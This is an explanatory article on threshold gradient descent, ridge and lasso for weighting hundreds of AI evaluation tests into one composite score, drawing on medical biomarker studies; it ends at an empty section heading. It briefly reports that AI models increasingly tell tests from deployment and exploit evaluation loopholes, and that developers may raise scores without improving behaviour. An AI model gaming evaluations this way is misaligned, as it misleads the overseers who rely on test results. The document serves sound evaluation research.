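# Threshold gradient descent for building composite scores from many AI evaluation signals

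## Composite scores of AI behaviour and the problem of fitting them

Threshold gradient descent is a statistical method for choosing and weighting many variables at once so that their weighted sum predicts an outcome. *Gradient Directed Regularization* (Friedman and Popescu, 2004) introduced the method, and medical researchers have since used it mainly to combine biomarkers (measurable signs of disease, such as the activity of a gene) in studies with far more biomarkers than patients. People who evaluate AI systems similarly run hundreds of tests on a few dozen models, and many of them want to combine the results into one number. No published study appears to have tested whether threshold gradient descent works for this purpose.

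Suppose an evaluator has run 500 behavioural tests on 40 AI models, and has also counted how often each AI model did harm in real use. The table might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| AI model | Test 1: harmful requests refused (%) | Test 2: harmless requests refused (%) | … | Test 500: false claims endorsed (%) | Outcome: harmful replies per 10,000 real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
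| 1 | 91 | 12 | … | 8 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 74 | 3 | … | 15 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 98 | 41 | … | 11 | 2.9 |
| … | … | … | … | … | … |
| 40 | 66 | 5 | … | 22 | 4.0 |

Each test result is a *signal*, meaning one measured number about a case. The 500 signals together are the *battery*. A *case* is one row of the table. Here a case is an AI model, but it could just as well be a single conversation, with the outputs of several monitoring programs as its signals. The last column is the *outcome*, the quantity that the score should predict; medical papers call it the gold standard. A *composite score* is a weighted sum of signals:

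S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₀₀x₅₀₀

where x₁ is the result on test 1 and w₁ is the weight on that test. Fitting the score means finding the weights.

The outcome needs its own column because a good test result does not guarantee good behaviour in use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, note that AI models now more often distinguish tests from real deployment, and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A single test also cannot replace the battery. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compares three safety benchmarks (standard tests with a fixed scoring rule) for AI agents and finds that they rank the same 18 AI models differently. The benchmarks target different behaviours, so their disagreement doesn't make any of them invalid, but a developer who looks at only one will miss what the others measure.

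Real tables are messier than the invented one. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 188 AI models on 316 benchmarks and could fill only 7.6% of the cells. After they merged duplicates and dropped the sparsest rows and columns, the table had 84 AI models and 133 benchmarks, with 23.3% of the cells filled. It still had more columns than rows, and none of the columns was an outcome in the sense used here. The imbalance gets much worse if every test question counts as a signal. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, worked with 5,067 questions from eight safety benchmarks and had valid scores on all of them for 134 AI models, which is about 38 signals per case.

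### Why least squares fails

The textbook way to fit a weighted sum is ordinary least squares. It picks the weights, plus a constant w₀, that make the total squared error as small as possible:

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w₀ − Sᵢ)²

where yᵢ is the outcome for case i and Sᵢ is its score. With many cases and few signals this normally has one answer. With more signals than cases it has infinitely many.

A small example with two cases and three signals, leaving out the constant, shows the problem. Suppose AI model A has signals (1, 0, 1) and outcome 3, while AI model B has signals (0, 1, 1) and outcome 2. The weights (3, 2, 0), (1, 0, 2) and (0, −1, 3) all reproduce both outcomes exactly. But for a third AI model with signals (1, 1, 0), they predict outcomes of 5, 1 and −1 respectively. Because all three sets of weights fit the known data perfectly, the data give no basis for choosing between them.

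In the table of 40 AI models, least squares has to find 501 numbers from 40 equations. Barring exact coincidences among the rows, a perfect fit exists, and at least 461 of the numbers could take any value while the others adjust to keep the fit perfect. A standard way to single out one solution is to choose the one whose squared weights have the smallest sum, which Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) derive in *Mathematics of Data Science*. That solution is unique but not necessarily good, since least squares would fit the outcome column just as perfectly if it held 40 throws of a die.

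This is *overfitting*: the weights match accidents of the particular cases in the table, so the score does worse on new ones. Linear regression with more variables than observations, and nothing to restrain it, is one of the examples that Bandeira and colleagues use to define the term. They split the expected squared error of a prediction into three parts:

expected error = bias² + variance + noise

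Bias is the error that would remain on average over many training samples. Variance is how much the prediction changes from one training sample to another. Noise is the part of the outcome that no score could predict. Overfitting is a problem of variance, and the usual remedy is to accept some bias to reduce the variance.

### Penalties and cross-validation

*Regularisation* does this by adding a penalty on large weights to the quantity that the fit minimises:

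Σᵢ (yᵢ − w₀ − Sᵢ)² + λ · P(w)

P(w) measures how large the weights are, and λ sets how strongly the fit penalises large weights. At λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares. At a very large λ all the weights go to zero, so the prediction for every case is the average outcome. Analysts usually rescale the signals to equal variance first, because otherwise the penalty would depend on whether a test's scores are percentages or fractions.

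The difference can be large on AI data. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated a "discrimination" for each question in a benchmark, meaning how sharply the question separates AI models that do well on the benchmark from those that do badly. They split the AI models randomly into two halves, used one half to pick the 25 most discriminating questions, and re-estimated the discrimination of those questions on the other half. Without regularisation, the questions kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests. With regularisation, they kept 68% and 76%. The data had no outcome column, but anyone who picks the best 25 of several hundred signals using about a hundred AI models should expect a similar drop.

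*Ridge regression* penalises the squares of the weights:

P(w) = Σⱼ wⱼ²

*Ridge Regression* (Hoerl and Kennard, 1970) proposed the ridge penalty for data in which the variables overlap. For any λ above zero, the fit has exactly one solution, even with more signals than cases. In the example with two AI models, a very small ridge penalty gives weights of about (1.33, 0.33, 1.67). Ridge spreads weight across signals that measure the same thing and almost never sets a weight to exactly zero, so the evaluator would have to keep running all 500 tests. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) uses a light ridge penalty to predict an AI model's missing benchmark scores from a selected few, and reports that more flexible predictors did not help. Its targets are other benchmark scores, which are easier to collect than data on harm in real use.

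The *lasso* penalises the absolute sizes of the weights instead:

P(w) = Σⱼ |wⱼ|

This small change makes many weights exactly zero, a property called sparsity. Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, explains why with the simple case of uncorrelated variables. Ridge shrinks every weight by the same proportion, so a small weight gets smaller but doesn't reach zero. The lasso takes the same amount off every weight and stops at zero, so small weights become exactly zero. In the example with two AI models, a very small lasso penalty gives weights close to (1, 0, 2), so the second test drops out. On data from prostate cancer patients, the lasso kept three of eight clinical measurements.

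Whether the lasso or ridge penalty works better depends on the true weights. Friedman and Popescu argue that the lasso should be more accurate when a few variables matter much more than the rest, and ridge when the true weights are all of similar size. They designed threshold gradient descent for cases in between, with an adjustable threshold that controls how unequal the weights become.

All of these methods require the analyst to choose a setting such as λ. She can't choose it by the fit to the 40 known cases, because λ = 0 always fits them best. *Cross-validation* instead chooses the value that best predicts cases left out of the fitting. The analyst shuffles the 40 AI models and divides them into, say, five groups of eight. For each candidate value of λ, she fits the weights on four groups, predicts the outcomes of the fifth, and records the error, repeating this until each group has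 been left out once. She then keeps the value with the smallest average error and fits the final weights on all 40 AI models. Tibshirani tried 15 values with five groups, which took 75 fits. The smallest average error slightly underestimates the error on new AI models, because the analyst used the same cases to choose λ. A stricter version, nested cross-validation, corrects for this.

### Where the weights come from

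The weights in a composite score can be fitted to an outcome, but for AI tests they usually aren't. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) advises on composite scores of all kinds. JRC's *Step 5*, a set of slides, lists equal weights, weights from statistical methods, and weights from public or expert opinion. Here it is more useful to group weights by what determines them: people, the correlations among the signals, or an outcome.

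Most published safety scores use prescribed weights, often a plain average. *Yuvion LLM* (2026), a report on an AI model for content safety, averages its benchmark scores, and the developers advise reading the average alongside the separate results. Prescribed weights need no outcome data and anyone can check them, but problems with them can go unnoticed. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) combines four sub-scores for twelve AI models with a geometric mean, which is equivalent to weighting their logarithms equally. Two of the four have a correlation of 0.996, so the composite in effect counts one thing twice, as the researchers point out.

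Equal weights are not neutral either. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a score that combines two errors, refusing harmless requests and answering harmful ones. This score favours permissive AI models when most of the test requests are harmless, and cautious models when most are harmful. Whoever chooses the mix of requests therefore also chooses how heavily to weight each error, perhaps unintentionally.

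The weights can instead come from correlations among the signals. Principal component analysis, the best-known technique of this kind, finds the weighted sum that captures as much of the variation among cases as possible. Factor analysis looks for a few hidden traits that would explain why the signals rise and fall together. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a published measure of general AI ability, also takes its weights from patterns in the test scores. These techniques can expose double counting. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a single factor explained 47% of the variation among AI models across their eight safety benchmarks, and that three factors explained 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Two of the benchmarks that reward refusing harmful requests had a correlation of 0.89, and both had strongly negative correlations with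 a benchmark that rewards answering harmless ones. An AI model can therefore raise its average score by refusing more requests of every kind. The correlations can't show whether strict refusal goes with less harm in real use, because the calculation doesn't use the outcome column.

The remaining option is to set the weights using the outcome itself, the last column of the table. Regression, ridge, the lasso and threshold gradient descent all do this, weighting each signal to the extent that it helps to predict the outcome. The simplest version relates one signal at a time to something outside the battery. *Safety, or Just Capability?* correlates AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents, with resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around an AI model's safeguards). Across 19 AI models, the correlation was 0.72 after adjusting for general knowledge, with a 95% interval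 from 0.17 to 0.97. Even for one signal, the data were compatible with anything from a weak relation to a nearly perfect one. A fitted composite score has to estimate hundreds of such relations jointly, often from not many more cases.

A score fitted to an outcome still depends on value judgements. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues argue that any combined score encodes a choice about how to value different behaviours, and fitting mostly moves that choice from the weights to the outcome column. The choice is then easier to debate, because there is one column to discuss instead of 500 weights. But if the outcome counts only harmful replies, a signal for needless refusals will be weighted by how well it predicts harmful replies, not by how much the refusals bother users.

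### The argument for threshold gradient descent

The attraction of the method is easy to state. It can handle more signals than cases, it can discard most of them, and it ties the rest to something people care about. For the resulting score to be worth using on AI models, though, five premises have to hold:

1. **Somebody has measured a worthwhile outcome on enough cases.** Without the last column there is nothing to fit, and a convenient but trivial outcome gives a score that predicts something trivial.
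2. **The signals and the AI models carry enough independent information.** Five hundred tests may measure only a handful of different things, and 40 AI models may include many close relatives.
3. **The measured accuracy holds on new cases.** The evaluator wants to know about the forty-first AI model, whose outcome nobody has seen yet.
4. **The fitted weights beat simple ones.** If a plain average of a few sensible tests predicts the outcome just as well, the extra machinery is not worth the trouble.
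5. **The relation survives once people act on the score.** Developers who know that a release depends on the score have a reason to raise the signals directly, whether or not the outcome improves with them.

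## How threshold gradient descent selects and weights signals

Threshold gradient descent starts with every weight at zero. In each round, it makes small changes to only the weights that would reduce the error fastest. The analyst stops before the score fits the known cases as closely as it can, and uses the weights from that point.

Friedman and Popescu fit the weights in two stages. The first traces a path of weight vectors from all zeros to the unrestricted fit, and the second chooses one point on that path. Ridge regression and the lasso also trace such paths as λ falls from a very large value towards zero, but their paths are different. The path matters because cross-validation can only choose among the points on it, so careful tuning won't help if none of them is close to the best weights.

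### The algorithm

The analyst first rescales every signal to mean zero and variance one. She picks a threshold τ between 0 and 1 and a small step size Δ, such as 0.01. With squared error, the quantity to reduce is

L = (1/2n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − w₀ − Sᵢ)²

which is the total squared error of ordinary least squares divided by twice the number of cases, n. The constant w₀ equals the average outcome throughout. The procedure is:

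1. Set every weight to zero.
2. Find each case's residual, rᵢ = yᵢ − w₀ − Sᵢ, which is the part of its outcome that the current score misses.
3. For each signal j, compute gⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢxᵢⱼ, where xᵢⱼ is the value of signal j for case i.
4. Set fⱼ = 1 if |gⱼ| is at least τ times the largest |g| of any signal. Otherwise set fⱼ = 0.
5. Add Δ · fⱼ · gⱼ to each weight wⱼ.
6. Record the weights and start the next round at step 2.

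Each gⱼ is a component of the negative gradient of L, the rate at which the error falls as wⱼ rises. It is also the covariance between signal j and the residuals, so a signal has a large gradient if it tracks the score's remaining errors.

The threshold is relative to the other gradients, not a fixed number, so weaker signals pass it as the largest gradients shrink. *Identification of genes associated with multiple cancers via integrative analysis* (Ma, Huang and Moran, 2009) describes the result for a close relative of the method. With τ near 0, many signals have nonzero weights after a few rounds, while with τ near 1, the score stays sparse for much longer but eventually becomes dense too. Sparsity therefore depends on both τ and the number of rounds.

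The analyst chooses both by cross-validation, as with λ in ridge regression or the lasso. Ma and colleagues also mention a cruder rule of stopping once the score contains a set number of signals. That could suit an evaluator who can run only 20 tests on each new AI model.

Threshold gradient descent selects and weights signals together because a signal's weight is the sum of the small changes made to it. A signal whose gradient hasn't passed the threshold by the stopping point has a weight of exactly zero, so it is not in the score. Once one version of a test has some weight, the residuals shrink, and the gradients of its near-copies shrink with them. A common shortcut selects signals first, by keeping the 20 tests most correlated with the outcome, and then fits weights to those, but all 20 could be versions of the same test.

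Each round takes little computation. With 500 tests and 40 AI models, computing the gradients takes 500 × 40 = 20,000 multiplications, and updating the scores takes at most 20,000 more. Doubling the number of tests doubles the work. *Following Curved Regularized Optimization Solution Paths* (Rosset, 2004) proposes a more exact way to follow a path, using second derivatives. Each step inverts a matrix with a row and a column for every signal, so the number of operations grows with the cube of the number of signals. For 500 tests, that is on the order of 125 million operations.

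The number of rounds can be large. Ryan Tibshirani (2015), in *A General Framework for Fast Stagewise Algorithms*, notes that a procedure equivalent to τ = 1 could easily need thousands of rounds to reach a score with tens of signals. Even so, an analysis by Friedman and Popescu with 15,154 signals and 259 cases took 2.5 minutes on a 2004 computer, including cross-validation.

### An example with three signals

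Suppose that signals 1 and 2 are the shares of harmful requests that an AI model answers on two similar benchmarks. They have a correlation of 0.9. Signal 3 is the share of false claims that it endorses, and correlates with neither. The outcome is the rate of harmful replies in real use, rescaled to variance one. The signals' covariances with it are 0.60, 0.57 and 0.20, so the gradients are:

g₁ = 0.60 − w₁ − 0.9w₂

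g₂ = 0.57 − 0.9w₁ − w₂

g₃ = 0.20 − w₃

The unrestricted fit is the point where all three are zero, at weights of about (0.46, 0.16, 0.20). It gives signal 1 almost three times the weight of signal 2, although the two are nearly equally good predictors. Their covariances differ by only 0.03, which could easily be chance with only 40 AI models, and swapping the covariances would swap the weights. This is a reason to stop before the end of the path.

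When **τ = 1**, only the weight with the largest gradient moves. With tiny steps, w₁ rises alone until it reaches 0.30. By then g₂ has fallen from 0.57 to 0.30, even though w₂ hasn't changed, because signal 1 has accounted for much of what signal 2 could explain. The two gradients are now equal, so w₁ and w₂ rise by equal amounts from here. The weight of signal 3 starts to rise when (w₁, w₂) reaches about (0.35, 0.05).

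**τ = 0.5.** A weight moves if its gradient is at least half the largest. With a step size of 0.1, the first three rounds are:

| Round | Gradients before the round | Half the largest | Signals that move | Weights after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600, 0.570, 0.200 | 0.300 | 1 and 2 | 0.060, 0.057, 0 |
| 2 | 0.489, 0.459, 0.200 | 0.244 | 1 and 2 | 0.109, 0.103, 0 |
| 3 | 0.399, 0.369, 0.200 | 0.199 | 1, 2 and 3 | 0.149, 0.140, 0.020 |

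Signal 3 enters in the third round because the threshold has dropped below its gradient, which hasn't changed. In round 13, g₂ falls below half the largest gradient, so w₂ stays at 0.27 for 14 rounds. It then starts to fall towards 0.16.

With **τ = 0**, every gradient passes the threshold, so the first round moves all three weights, to (0.060, 0.057, 0.020). After 20 rounds they are about (0.33, 0.28, 0.18), and the weight of signal 2 has just peaked. The weights converge very slowly at the end, with signals 1 and 2 taking more than 300 rounds to get within 0.005 of their final weights.

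All three paths end at the same point, but stopping early gives different scores depending on τ. When w₁ reaches 0.30, the weights are (0.30, 0, 0) at τ = 1 and about (0.30, 0.27, 0.14) at τ = 0. The score at τ = 1 requires running only one benchmark instead of three. Stopping after two rounds at τ = 0.5 gives similar weights to the two overlapping benchmarks and none to signal 3, which no stopping point at τ = 0 or τ = 1 does.

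When there are more signals than cases, the paths for different values of τ can differ even at their ends. In the earlier example with two AI models, the path for τ = 0 ends at about (1.33, 0.33, 1.67), the same weights that ridge regression gives with a very small penalty. With tiny steps, the path for τ = 1 ends at (1, 0, 2), the same weights that the lasso gives with a very small penalty.

### Why τ = 0 resembles ridge regression

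At τ = 0 the method is ordinary gradient descent with early stopping. We can see why it resembles ridge regression by replacing signals 1 and 2 with their sum and difference, each divided by √2. These two combinations are uncorrelated. The sum has a variance of 1.9, and the difference has a variance of only 0.1 because scores on the two benchmarks are usually close.

Both methods give each combination a fraction of its unrestricted weight, and the fraction depends on the variance v:

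gradient descent after k rounds: 1 − (1 − Δv)ᵏ

ridge regression: v / (v + λ/n)

After 20 rounds with a step size of 0.1, gradient descent has given the sum 99% of its full weight, compared with 88% for signal 3 and 18% for the difference. Ridge regression with λ/n = 0.5 gives them 79%, 67% and 17%. Both methods fit what the two benchmarks share long before they fit the difference between them, so the benchmarks get similar weights. Friedman and Popescu observe that gradient descent equalises the weights of correlated signals even more than ridge regression does.

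Later work bounds the gap between gradient descent and ridge regression. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, match the two methods by setting the stopping time (the number of rounds times the step size) to the inverse of the ridge penalty, as in the comparison above. They prove that with infinitely small steps, gradient descent's expected error is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, prove that under standard assumptions the avoidable part of gradient descent's prediction error is at most a constant times that of ridge regression. They also show that on some problems, ridge regression's avoidable error keeps growing relative to gradient descent's as the data grow, even with the best possible λ.

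*Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) supports using the explicit penalty. It compares both approaches with an optimally tuned ridge fit in high dimensions, and finds that early stopping alone matches the ridge fit only in degenerate cases. This is compatible with the "within a constant factor" result, which still allows an error 50% larger. For an evaluator with 40 AI models, neither method is a safe default, and trying both takes little effort. All of these results are for τ = 0, so they do not cover the thresholds that make the method distinctive.

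### Why τ = 1 resembles the lasso

At any point on the lasso path, all signals with non-zero weights have gradients of the same size, and no other signal has a larger one. The rule for τ = 1 produces the same pattern because it keeps moving the weight with the largest gradient, which shrinks that gradient until another one matches it. In the example, at the weights (0.30, 0, 0), the gradients are 0.30, 0.30 and 0.20, which satisfies the lasso condition.

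The two paths in the example are identical if the steps are small enough. Ryan Tibshirani explains that this holds whenever each lasso weight only moves away from zero as the penalty falls, but that real data rarely meet this condition. When a better combination of signals becomes available, the lasso may cut the weight of a signal it has already picked, even though that signal's gradient still points upwards. Threshold gradient descent can't do this, because it moves a weight only in the direction of its gradient.

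*Forward stagewise regression and the monotone lasso* (Hastie and Taylor, 2007) shows that the lasso reduces the squared error as fast as possible for each unit added to the sum of the absolute weights. The procedure equivalent to τ = 1 reduces it as fast as possible for each unit of total change in the weights, counting both increases and decreases. With correlated signals, the lasso can repeatedly add a signal to the score and remove it, while the weights at τ = 1 change more steadily. The two methods are therefore likely to pick different tests when an evaluator's tests overlap. According to Ryan Tibshirani, they still predict about equally well in simulations, but no theory guarantees this.

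### Thresholds in between

Rosset warns that gradient methods can follow the path of penalised fits only under strict conditions that an analyst cannot test. His own algorithm provably stays close to that path, but his analysis assumes at least as many cases as signals, and he considers the algorithm practical for up to several hundred signals. The table here has only 40 AI models as cases and 500 tests as signals, so it doesn't meet that assumption and is near the upper end of the practical range. Threshold gradient descent is therefore safer to treat as a separate method than as a fast way to compute a penalised fit.

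The elastic net, which combines a ridge penalty and a lasso penalty, is the most similar penalised method. *Elastic Gradient Descent* (Allerbo, Jonasson and Jörnsten, 2022) studies a method with the same threshold rule as Friedman and Popescu's but a slightly different update. Its paths are similar, but not identical, to the elastic net's. The elastic net pulls every weight towards zero and drops a signal when its weight reaches zero. The threshold rule instead freezes a weight at its current value when its gradient is small, as happened to w₂ in rounds 13 to 26. A high threshold therefore keeps new signals from entering the composite score but does little to remove those it already includes.

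This makes the selection steadier. On a dataset of diabetes patients with ten variables, Allerbo and colleagues found that their method passed through 3 selections of variables at a threshold of 0.3 and 7 at 0.7, compared with 10 and 11 for the elastic net. But in simulations, the basic version of their method sometimes kept every irrelevant variable, and the elastic net was more reliable in this respect.

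Taking finite steps also makes the path approximate. With a step size of 0.1, signal 3 enters the example at τ = 0.5 when the first two weights are (0.109, 0.103). With infinitely small steps, it would enter at about (0.108, 0.102). Zhang (2007) derives the continuous paths in *Continuous Generalized Gradient Descent*. They consist of smooth pieces that solve differential equations, and he shows that computing them with series expansions is more accurate and more efficient than taking small steps. An analyst who uses ordinary steps can halve the step size and check that the chosen score barely changes.

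### Variants for test batteries

**Non-negative weights.** An evaluator may want to rule out negative weights on tests where a higher result is plainly worse. Suppose the covariance of signal 2 in the example were 0.50 instead of 0.57. The unrestricted weights would be about (0.79, −0.21, 0.20), so a developer could improve its score by answering more harmful requests in the second benchmark. Friedman and Popescu prevent this with a check before the algorithm applies the threshold. If the next step would push a weight below zero, the algorithm sets that weight to zero and ignores the signal when it looks for the largest gradient. The constrained path would end at (0.60, 0, 0.20), which explains 40.0% of the variance in the outcome instead of 40.8%. The evaluator can constrain all the weights or only some of them.

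**Robust losses.** Squared error gives great influence to a case with a very large residual, such as an AI model with an unusual group of users. The Huber loss limits this by capping the residuals in step 3 at some value δ:

gⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ max(−δ, min(δ, rᵢ)) xᵢⱼ

Friedman and Popescu reset δ in every round, for example to the 80th percentile of the absolute residuals, which treats a fifth of the cases as possible outliers. For yes-or-no outcomes coded as 1 and −1, they propose a "ramp" loss, which limits predictions to the range from −1 to 1. A case whose prediction falls outside that range drops out of the gradient. A harmful conversation that a reviewer mislabelled as harmless therefore affects the weights at first, but stops affecting them once its score passes the limit on the harmful side. The other steps stay the same, and the algorithm also works with any other loss that has a gradient,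 including a smoothed version of the AUC (the chance that a positive case outscores a negative one).

**Ordered signals.** Some signals have a natural order, such as the outputs of one monitor at successive turns of a conversation. If neighbouring signals should have similar weights, the analyst can smooth the gradients across neighbours before applying the threshold. Friedman and Popescu found that this smoothing helps much less when the signals already vary smoothly, as a monitor's outputs might.

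**Separate thresholds for two groups.** A battery may combine a few careful expert assessments with hundreds of automated tests. With a single threshold, the automated tests can keep the assessments out of the score. *Combining Clinical and Genomic Covariates via Cov-TGDR* (Ma and Huang, 2007) addresses the same problem for a handful of clinical measurements and thousands of genes. Cov-TGDR changes only step 4. It compares each gradient with the largest one in its own group, and each group has its own threshold. Setting the threshold for the expert assessments to 0 would keep all of them in the score while still selecting among the tests.

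Ma and Huang used data on 97 breast cancer patients, with 7 clinical measurements and the 500 genes that correlated most strongly with the outcome. They chose thresholds of 1.0 for the clinical measurements and 0.9 for the genes by cross-validation, and the final score kept 3 measurements and 51 genes. In this variant, the largest gradient in each group always passes that group's threshold, so the best signal in a useless group still gets some weight. In the three-signal example, signal 3's weight would change from the first round if it had a group to itself.

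Three companies might run the same tests but record harm in different ways, so pooling their data would mix incompatible scales. Ma and Huang (2009), in *Regularized gene selection in cancer microarray meta-analysis*, fit a separate set of weights to each dataset but select the signals jointly. The algorithm adds up each signal's gradients across the datasets and applies the threshold to the sums. If a signal passes, its weight in each dataset changes according to the gradient in that dataset. A signal with moderate effects in every dataset can therefore be selected over one with a large effect in a single dataset, and opposite effects in different datasets cancel out. On four liver cancer datasets with samples from 125 patients in total, this method misclassified 16% of the samples, compared with 29% for threshold gradient descent on the pooled data.

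Joint selection makes sense if the same signals matter in every dataset. If the datasets record different harms, such as dangerous advice and leaks of private data, some signals may matter for only one of them. Ma, Huang and Moran add a second threshold for this situation. After a signal passes the first threshold, its weight changes only in the datasets where its gradient is large compared with its largest gradient in any dataset. The second threshold makes tuning harder because each pair of thresholds has its own path, and they tried 441 pairs (21 values of each threshold).

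**Repeated measurements.** An evaluator could run the battery once before release and then measure harm in each of the following months. The monthly outcomes of one AI model are likely to be similar, so they carry less information than the same number of outcomes from different AI models. Tian, Wang and Suarez-Farinas (2021), in *GEE-TGDR*, combine threshold gradient descent with generalised estimating equations, a standard technique for such data. Their algorithm differs from the original in three ways:

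- Each time point has its own weights, and step 4 compares only gradients from the same time point.
- The gradient takes into account how strongly a case's residuals at different times correlate.
- After each round, the algorithm estimates those correlations again from the new residuals.

Tian and colleagues applied the method to 30 psoriasis patients, using 662 RNA molecules measured before treatment to predict the severity of the disease at four times. The analyst has to assume a pattern for the correlations between severity measurements at different times. Three of the four patterns they tried selected nearly the same list of about ten molecules. The fourth, in which the correlation fades as the measurements get further apart, selected only one molecule and predicted less well. The method also estimates a separate weight for each signal at each time, so 500 tests and 12 monthly outcomes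 would require 6,000 weights and produce 12 composite scores instead of one.

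## How the threshold performs with many, noisy or correlated signals

Friedman and Popescu first tested their method on simulated data, where they knew the best possible weights and could measure how far each fitted score fell short. The best threshold depended on how many useless signals the data contained, and a bad choice could more than triple the error.

### A simulation with five hidden causes

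In the simulation, five hidden causes drive the outcome:

y = 5l₁ + 4l₂ + 3l₃ + 2l₄ + l₅ + error

The causes are unobserved and independent, and each has a variance of one. Each cause has 20 signals, and each signal equals its cause plus its own error. Errors account for a fifth of the variance of every signal and of the outcome, so any two signals of the same cause have a correlation of 0.8. In AI evaluation, the causes might be five tendencies of models, such as flattery or recklessness, each measured by 20 imperfect tests.

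Friedman and Popescu added 0, 900 or 9,900 signals of pure noise to these 100 useful ones. For each version they generated 100 datasets of 150 cases and fitted scores at 11 values of τ, choosing the stopping point by three-fold cross-validation. They measured error as the average gap between each score's predictions on 10,000 new cases and those of the best possible weights, which leaves out the part of the outcome that no score could predict.

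| Noise signals added | Best τ | Extra error at τ = 0 | Extra error at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | almost 60% |
| 900 | about 0.5 | about 50% | about 50% |
| 9,900 | 0.6 to 0.7 | 260% | 30% |

With no noise signals, any τ up to about 0.4 did roughly as well as τ = 0.

An analyst with real data has to estimate the best τ. When Friedman and Popescu chose τ and the stopping point together by cross-validation, the error was around 5% higher than at the best fixed τ. With 900 noise signals, that is still about 30% below the error at τ = 0 or τ = 1. But the simulation favors intermediate thresholds because every useful signal has 19 near-copies. If five isolated tests had carried all the information, τ = 1 would probably have done best.

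### Why correlated groups favour an intermediate threshold

In this simulation, a single signal shares 80% of its variance with its cause. The average of all 20 signals in the group shares 99%, because their errors mostly cancel out. A good score therefore spreads its weight over the whole group. τ = 1 tends not to do this, because raising one signal's weight shrinks the gradients of its near-copies. In one dataset with 9,900 noise signals, τ = 1 gave non-zero weights to only 29 of the 100 useful signals.

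At τ = 0 the noise signals cause the trouble. In the same dataset, their average weight was a quarter of the average useful weight, but there were 99 times as many of them, so their total weight was about 25 times as large. Their contributions partly cancel out, but evidently not enough. At τ = 0.6 the average noise weight was only 1.5% of the average useful weight, almost as low as the 1.4% at τ = 1.

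A rough calculation for the first round shows how the threshold separates signals of the causes from noise signals. If the outcome has a variance of one, each signal's gradient in that round is its correlation with the outcome. The true correlations are about 0.54 for signals of the strongest cause and 0.43, 0.32, 0.22 and 0.11 for the others. Noise signals have a true correlation of zero, but with 150 cases the largest chance correlation is typically about 0.27 among 900 noise signals and 0.32 among 9,900. These values are 50% and 59% of 0.54, close to the thresholds that worked best, though the match is partly luck because the gradients change in every round. A threshold of 0.6 initially blocks nearly all of the noise, while the 20 signals of the strongest cause tend to pass together because their gradients are similar.

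By the same calculation, with a sample of only 40 AI models and 500 useless, unrelated tests, the largest chance correlation would typically be about 0.49. A test as good as the best ones in this simulation would barely stand out from the useless ones, whatever the value of τ.

Friedman and Popescu varied the simulation in three other ways:

- **Non-negative weights.** No signal in the simulation deserves a negative weight. Ruling out negative weights made almost no difference without noise signals, but it reduced the error substantially with 900 or 9,900 of them. The gain was largest at low thresholds, where the unconstrained method gives many noise signals sizeable negative weights. An evaluator can expect this benefit only if she knows in which direction each test should count.
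- **Extreme outcomes.** They added 15 cases with outcome errors ten times the usual size to the version with 9,900 noise signals. The error of the squared-error fit more than doubled. With a Huber loss that treated a fifth of the cases as possible outliers, it rose by 15%. When there were no outliers, this protection cost 7%.
- **Yes-or-no outcomes.** When the score only had to predict whether the outcome was above average, its error rate depended much less on τ and on the number of noise signals. Errors in the weights matter only if they push a case across the cutoff.

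### Prostate cancer and 15,154 signals

Friedman and Popescu also analysed real data with a yes-or-no outcome, using tissue samples from 259 men with raised levels of prostate-specific antigen, a protein that doctors use to decide who needs a biopsy. Biopsies had found cancer in 69 of the men and benign conditions in the other 190. The signals were the heights of each sample's mass spectrum (a profile of its molecules, sorted by mass) at 15,154 points. Friedman and Popescu counted a missed cancer as three times as bad as a false alarm and measured errors by ten-fold cross-validation.

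| τ | False alarms | Missed cancers | Total errors | Non-zero weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 | 3 | 13 | 39 |
| 0.8 | 11 | 3 | 14 | 151 |
| 0.6 | 8 | 3 | 11 | 546 |
| 0.4 | 7 | 3 | 10 | 4,347 |
| 0.2 | 13 | 4 | 17 | 9,372 |
| 0.0 | 13 | 6 | 19 | 15,154 |
| Chosen within the training data | 10 | 3 | 13 | varies |

Calling every sample benign would have produced 69 errors, so the spectra contained useful information. The τ = 0.4 row has the fewest errors, 10, but picking it from the table means using the test results to choose a setting. For the last row, Friedman and Popescu instead chose τ separately within each of the ten training sets. That procedure made 13 errors, with the same number of each kind as τ = 1, which used 39 weights.

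The difference between 10 and 13 errors is very weak evidence that τ = 0.4 is more accurate than τ = 1. Suppose the two scores disagreed about only three men, and the score at τ = 0.4 was right about all of them. If the scores were equally accurate, all three disagreements would still favor the same score a quarter of the time, and any further disagreements would make the evidence weaker. For 13 errors in 259 cases, a 95% interval for the true error rate runs from about 3% to 8%. The nine-error gap between τ = 0.4 and τ = 0 is more suggestive, but whether it could easily be chance depends on how often those two scores disagreed, which Friedman and Popescu don't report.

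The number of weights matters more to an AI evaluator than it did in this example. One run of a mass spectrometer produces all 15,154 signals, so a score with 4,347 weights costs no more to use than one with 39, whereas each additional AI test adds to the cost of an evaluation. If the accuracy is indistinguishable, the evaluator should prefer the score with 39 weights. Cross-validation won't necessarily select that score, because its choice is based only on accuracy. In the ten training sets it selected τ = 0.4 five times, 0.6 three times, 0.2 twice and 1.0 never. A common remedy is to take the sparsest score whose cross-validated error is within one standard error of the lowest.

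### Sparse scores and overlapping genes

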